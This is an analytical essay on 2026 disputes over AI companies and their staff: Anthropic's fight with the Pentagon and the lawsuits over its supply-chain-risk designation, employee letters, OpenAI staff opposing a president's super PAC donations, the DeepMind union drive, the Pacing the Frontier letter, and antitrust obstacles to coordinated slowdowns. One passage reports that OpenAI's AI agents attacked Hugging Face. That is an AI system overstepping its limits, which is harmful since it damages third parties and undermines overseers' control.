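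The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Dario Amodei until the afternoon of Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. In a public statement the day before the deadline, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make the company drop its restrictions. He pointed out that the label would imply Claude was a danger to national security, while using the Act would imply it was essential. He refused to change the terms.

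That contradiction gave Anthropic some reason to doubt the threats, because a government that needed Claude badly enough to commandeer it would hurt itself by banning it. President Trump and Hegseth nevertheless announced a ban on social media on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth issued a formal order on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told its staff to remove all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them for Pentagon work. There is no public sign that the government used the Defense Production Act.

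The formal order was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement, which had forbidden military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power, so Anthropic might have lost the data centres it needed if they had been forced to choose between the two customers. Under the order, they could keep supplying Anthropic, and contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

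Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin set aside one of the designations on 27 August. The law behind it concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and Lin held that it did not cover a supplier enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. She also found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

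On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic did this when it trained restrictions into Claude, and that its motives made no difference. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for being honest and open about its restrictions.

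The September ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude and restricting its own contractors, because it needs only one valid designation to do so. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering seeking further review. Under the majority's reasoning, the Pentagon could probably apply the same label to any supplier that trains limits into its models, which also gives the Pentagon more leverage over Anthropic's competitors.

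The ultimatum failed to change Anthropic's terms because the company could afford the penalty. The whole contract was worth less than 1% of the revenue Anthropic later reported for the twelve months to September 2026, and investors valued the company at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading that November. Amodei had also refused in public, so backing down would have damaged his standing with staff and customers who had read his reasons.

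The Pentagon could manage without Anthropic too. By early May it had agreements with OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Both sides had good alternatives, so neither had much to gain from a compromise. If Lin was right about the officials' motives, they may also have cared more about what other companies would conclude than about changing Anthropic's mind. Those companies had commercial reasons to sign anyway, and the public record does not show how much they feared the same treatment.

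### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating over the arrangement that Anthropic was refusing. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories argued that the Pentagon could play the companies off against one another only while none of them knew where the others stood.

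The letter was an attempt to create common knowledge across two competing companies, Google and OpenAI. It worked among the staff, who could see that their counterparts at the other company agreed with them. But executives made the decision, and a Google executive who read the letter learned nothing about what Altman would do. If Google expected OpenAI to sign with the military, it could expect to lose a customer by refusing, without changing what the military could buy.

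The letter had asked OpenAI to hold out, but the company announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after the government had moved against Anthropic. Altman said the agreement preserved limits on domestic surveillance and the use of force. He later admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and the company added more explicit wording against spying on Americans. Staff criticism may have contributed to that change, but customers and the press were also complaining.

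Two months later, in late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed another letter opposing the deal, but Google kept it. A spokeswoman said the company remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That principle is close to Anthropic's position, but Anthropic had insisted on writing the limits into its contract.

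Google had given up Project Maven in 2018 after staff protested. Current and former employees told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had since taken away much of their leverage. The Pentagon had also become harder to refuse, because it had by then shown how it would treat a supplier that refused. The signatories of 2026 had not said what they would do if their employers signed, so an executive could reasonably expect nearly all of them to stay in their jobs.

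One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been very direct, and that employees drew attention to a problem and tried to make the project too burdensome for the company to keep. On that view, the February letter drew attention to the problem but added little to the burden.

### OpenAI's staff and Leading the Future

OpenAI employees achieved more with a campaign about personal donations to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each.

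Brockman said he had donated to the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity, but staff worried that politicians would mistake the group's views for OpenAI's. In the spring of 2026 they raised the matter with the company's global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, an employee told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The number of attendees is not public.

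OpenAI responded on 1 June with a blog post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of the post, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). In the post, the company said that it had never donated to a super PAC and did not direct Leading the Future. It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views." It also criticised astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular movement.

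The statement required little of OpenAI, but it was useful to the people who had asked for it. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, noted that staff could now show it to congressional aides. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy about the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC.

Transformer found the statement incomplete. OpenAI acknowledges that Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated campaign group Build American AI, had told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work, and that the corporate funders "all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that OpenAI gave any money. Leamer may have been treating Brockman's donation as OpenAI's, which was the confusion that worried the staff.

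Discussion continued on the company's Slack and included a warning that researchers might go to Anthropic. The warning was easy to believe because Anthropic's founders had made the same move, and Anthropic wanted the same skills and viewed regulation more favourably. But it was a prediction about other people's behaviour, without names or a date, so managers could not tell how many would leave.

About ten days after the blog post, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that Leading the Future kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time", although the super PAC had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the New York Times obtained the message and published the news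 on 30 September.

In July, before that decision became public, four employees donated to the Guardrails Alliance, a new rival group that wants closer oversight of leading AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000. The safety researcher Gabriel Wu, the alignment researcher Julie Steele and Wolfe gave $5,000 each, according to HRKatha. Their combined $215,000 was less than a hundredth of what the Brockmans had already given.

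The donors also could not match their opponents' election spending. Mission Local reported that the Guardrails Alliance spent nearly $300,000 supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, while Leading the Future's network spent $6 million against him. But the donations could embarrass OpenAI's leadership, because the company's own safety researchers were paying to oppose its president.

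Brockman's message is the best evidence that the staff changed his mind, because in it he expressed regret for the distraction to people at OpenAI. The Guardrails Alliance also credits pressure from inside and outside the company, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

The dates suggest that staff pressure was not the only cause. In February the super PAC had told The New York Times to expect the second donation in the first quarter of 2026, but the quarter ended without it, weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. He was also a defendant in Musk's trial that spring, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, which gave its executives another reason to avoid controversy. The staff donations cannot explain his message because they came a month after it.

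Most likely, Brockman was already hesitating and complaints from colleagues helped him decide to stop giving. He could do so without breaking any known contract, and could blame the distraction without admitting that the critics were right. He did not get back the $25 million he had given, and he left himself free to give again.

During these weeks, OpenAI also stopped supporting an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Employees had expressed disappointment at its support for the first bill. Leading the Future and its affiliate later moved in the same direction, even though the super PAC had spent millions opposing Bores. OpenAI's change of policy may have mattered more than Brockman's money, because Leading the Future still had plenty of other funding. Nobody has established how much the staff influenced that change.

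### The union drive at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in London had more time to organise and chose a more formal route. By late April 2025, two months after Google dropped its weapons pledge, about 300 of them were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to a Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (2025). They objected to selling AI to defence groups with ties to the Israeli government.

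The CWU publicly backed the drive in May 2026, days after Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon. It announced that 98% of its voting members at DeepMind had supported a request for recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union on behalf of a defined group of staff. The result is weak evidence of opinion across the whole office, because only union members could vote. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, jointly asked to represent about 1,000 people.

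The organisers wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore the 2018 promise. They also asked for an independent ethics body and for employees to have the individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. They gave management 10 working days to recognise the unions or agree to mediated talks. Otherwise, they would start a legal process to compel recognition. The CWU also spoke of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

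Unlike many deadlines in these disputes, this one was backed by a legal procedure, which management could delay but not avoid by waiting. On 19 May DeepMind rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that the talks could last 20 working days, or longer if the two sides extended them. The unions could apply for compulsory recognition only if the talks failed.

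The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, said that management had handed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as a formality. DeepMind says it has acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of the union. On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which retells a WIRED report.

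The unions applied under rules that had become much easier to meet in April. Paris Smith's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) explains that unions now have to show only that 10% of the group are members, and no longer have to prove that a majority would probably support them. They then need a simple majority of the votes cast. Under the old rules, at least 40% of the whole group also had to vote in favour.

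Suppose the group has 1,200 people, the figure organisers now use. The unions need 120 members to apply. If 700 people vote, 351 votes are enough to win, whereas the old rules would have required 480. Staff who are unsure can therefore abstain without counting against the unions. Because the ballot is secret, nobody has to be the first to sign.

Winning the ballot would not give staff a say over military contracts. When DeepMind turned down the unions in May, it described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company now argues it would have to negotiate only on those subjects. British law on compulsory recognition supports that argument, since it requires bargaining on those three subjects unless the two sides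 agree to add others. A strike called solely to cancel a contract with a foreign army might also fall outside the legal protection for strikers, which covers disputes over matters such as working conditions and the allocation of work. A right to refuse certain projects would probably be easier to present as a working condition.

Recognition could still strengthen the staff, who would have elected representatives, regular meetings with management and practice in acting together. Steinhorn, who writes sympathetically about the drive, reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has gone years without layoffs. Organisers told her they wanted a union before companies could claim that AI had made the researchers replaceable. Their time is limited, because a strike threatens a laboratory less as more of its research is automated.

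Sofia Liguori, who had worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids, helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026. The day after Google announced the Pentagon contract, she stopped work alone, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October and said, "We should have gone on strike this year", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

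Liguori did gain something by leaving. She published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reported that after the publicity, DeepMind began looking at changing those clauses for existing staff too. OpenAI had made a similar retreat in 2024, when the publication of its exit papers alarmed remaining staff. In both cases, the company could fix the problem more easily than it could give up a military contract it wanted to keep.

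In November Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, hold meetings in its offices and contact its British employees, as new access rules required. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but excludes DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. It gives Prospect a chance to recruit but no right to bargain. At the start of December DeepMind's staff were still waiting for their ballot, and Google still had the contracts they opposed.

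### Pacing the Frontier

The largest campaign of 2026 was addressed to the US government and asked nothing of the signatories' employers. *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence statement published on 28 July, asks the government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means using AI systems to build their successors, which many researchers fear could become too fast for people to supervise.

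The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which governments could use if they ever needed to, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A researcher who opposed a slowdown that summer could still sign. Some news coverage made the request sound broader. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), for example, presented it as a call to slow down.

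The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building leading AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at the leading laboratories.

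Several signatories were people a staff letter would normally try to influence. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed. OpenAI endorsed the aim as a company. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Employees had little reason to fear signing a letter their bosses had signed, which probably helped it grow but also means that the number of names does not measure how many people would defy their employer.

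Company leaders later went further. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He opposed a general pause. He announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only with adequate safeguards.

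The letter may not have caused the leaders' later statements, because a week before it, OpenAI had disclosed its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He then said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. The incident could have persuaded both the staff who signed and the leaders, who might then have said the same things without the letter.

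Amodei signed the letter and supported pacing in July, so his statements in September and November may only show that he still did. The training delay also differs from what the letter requested, because it is one company's decision and involves no government or international tools. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and gave security and alignment as his reasons. The delay came less than two weeks after Anthropic listed its shares, when it could no longer disrupt the sale.

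Better evidence might come from internal minutes or messages showing that managers had discussed the letter before deciding, or had changed a plan because they expected signatories to leave. The letter would also look more important if companies with many signatories slowed down and similar ones with few did not, although cautious companies may also attract employees who are likely to sign. No such evidence is public. The letter may well have helped modestly by showing leaders that many of their own and their competitors' employees would welcome a slowdown.

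Support from company leaders did not protect every signatory in other disputes. Later in 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared it with an outside safety organisation. All three had recently voiced alarm in public, and they believe OpenAI dismissed them for advocating safety. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI denies this and says there was a further breach of trust, which it has not described. Mowshowitz expects the dismissals to discourage others from speaking out, whether or not the accusation is true.

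### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to the others. The obvious remedy is a pledge to wait if others do. Staff can make such pledges to one another with little legal risk, but companies that compete for the same customers may break the law by doing so.

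American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If three companies each planned to release a better chatbot in March but agreed to wait until June, customers would have to use older products for three months, and none of the companies would have to cut its prices to keep up with a competitor. A court could regard that as an agreement to limit output, one of the classic harms the law exists to prevent.

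A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. AI companies could argue that they want to limit a hazard, not protect their fees. They might succeed, particularly with a narrow agreement about testing or security, but they would be taking a risk.

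Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers must prove that an agreement existed. Companies may legally watch one another and reach the same decision separately, and a chief executive may say publicly that slowing down would be wise. The case becomes stronger if one leader offers to wait provided the others do and they accept, even if the whole exchange takes place in interviews.

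The same distinction explains why Anthropic could delay its own training run with little antitrust risk. It made the decision alone and asked for no promise in return. That also left its competitors free to use the six weeks to catch up or move further ahead. Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits would bind competitors too, so it would need much more careful legal design.

*Pacing the Frontier* avoids most of these problems. Employees do not sell chatbots, so they are not the competitors whose agreement would restrict supply. They also addressed the government, and American courts generally protect joint requests for a policy change, even from competitors who would profit from it. If Congress then ordered every company to wait, the companies would be obeying a law instead of carrying out a private agreement.

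The protection is weaker when the signatories run the companies. Amodei can probably sign a letter to the government safely, but the letter would be harder to defend if he had also made Altman a private promise about release dates. The February letter also carried more legal risk than the July one, because in it staff asked two competitors to refuse the same customer on the same terms. The staff were free to ask, but if Google and OpenAI had responded by agreeing with each other to turn the Pentagon away, the government could have accused them of an illegal boycott.

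The companies disagree about how much this antitrust uncertainty should hold them back. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but said they would welcome guidance from regulators on what competitors may discuss.
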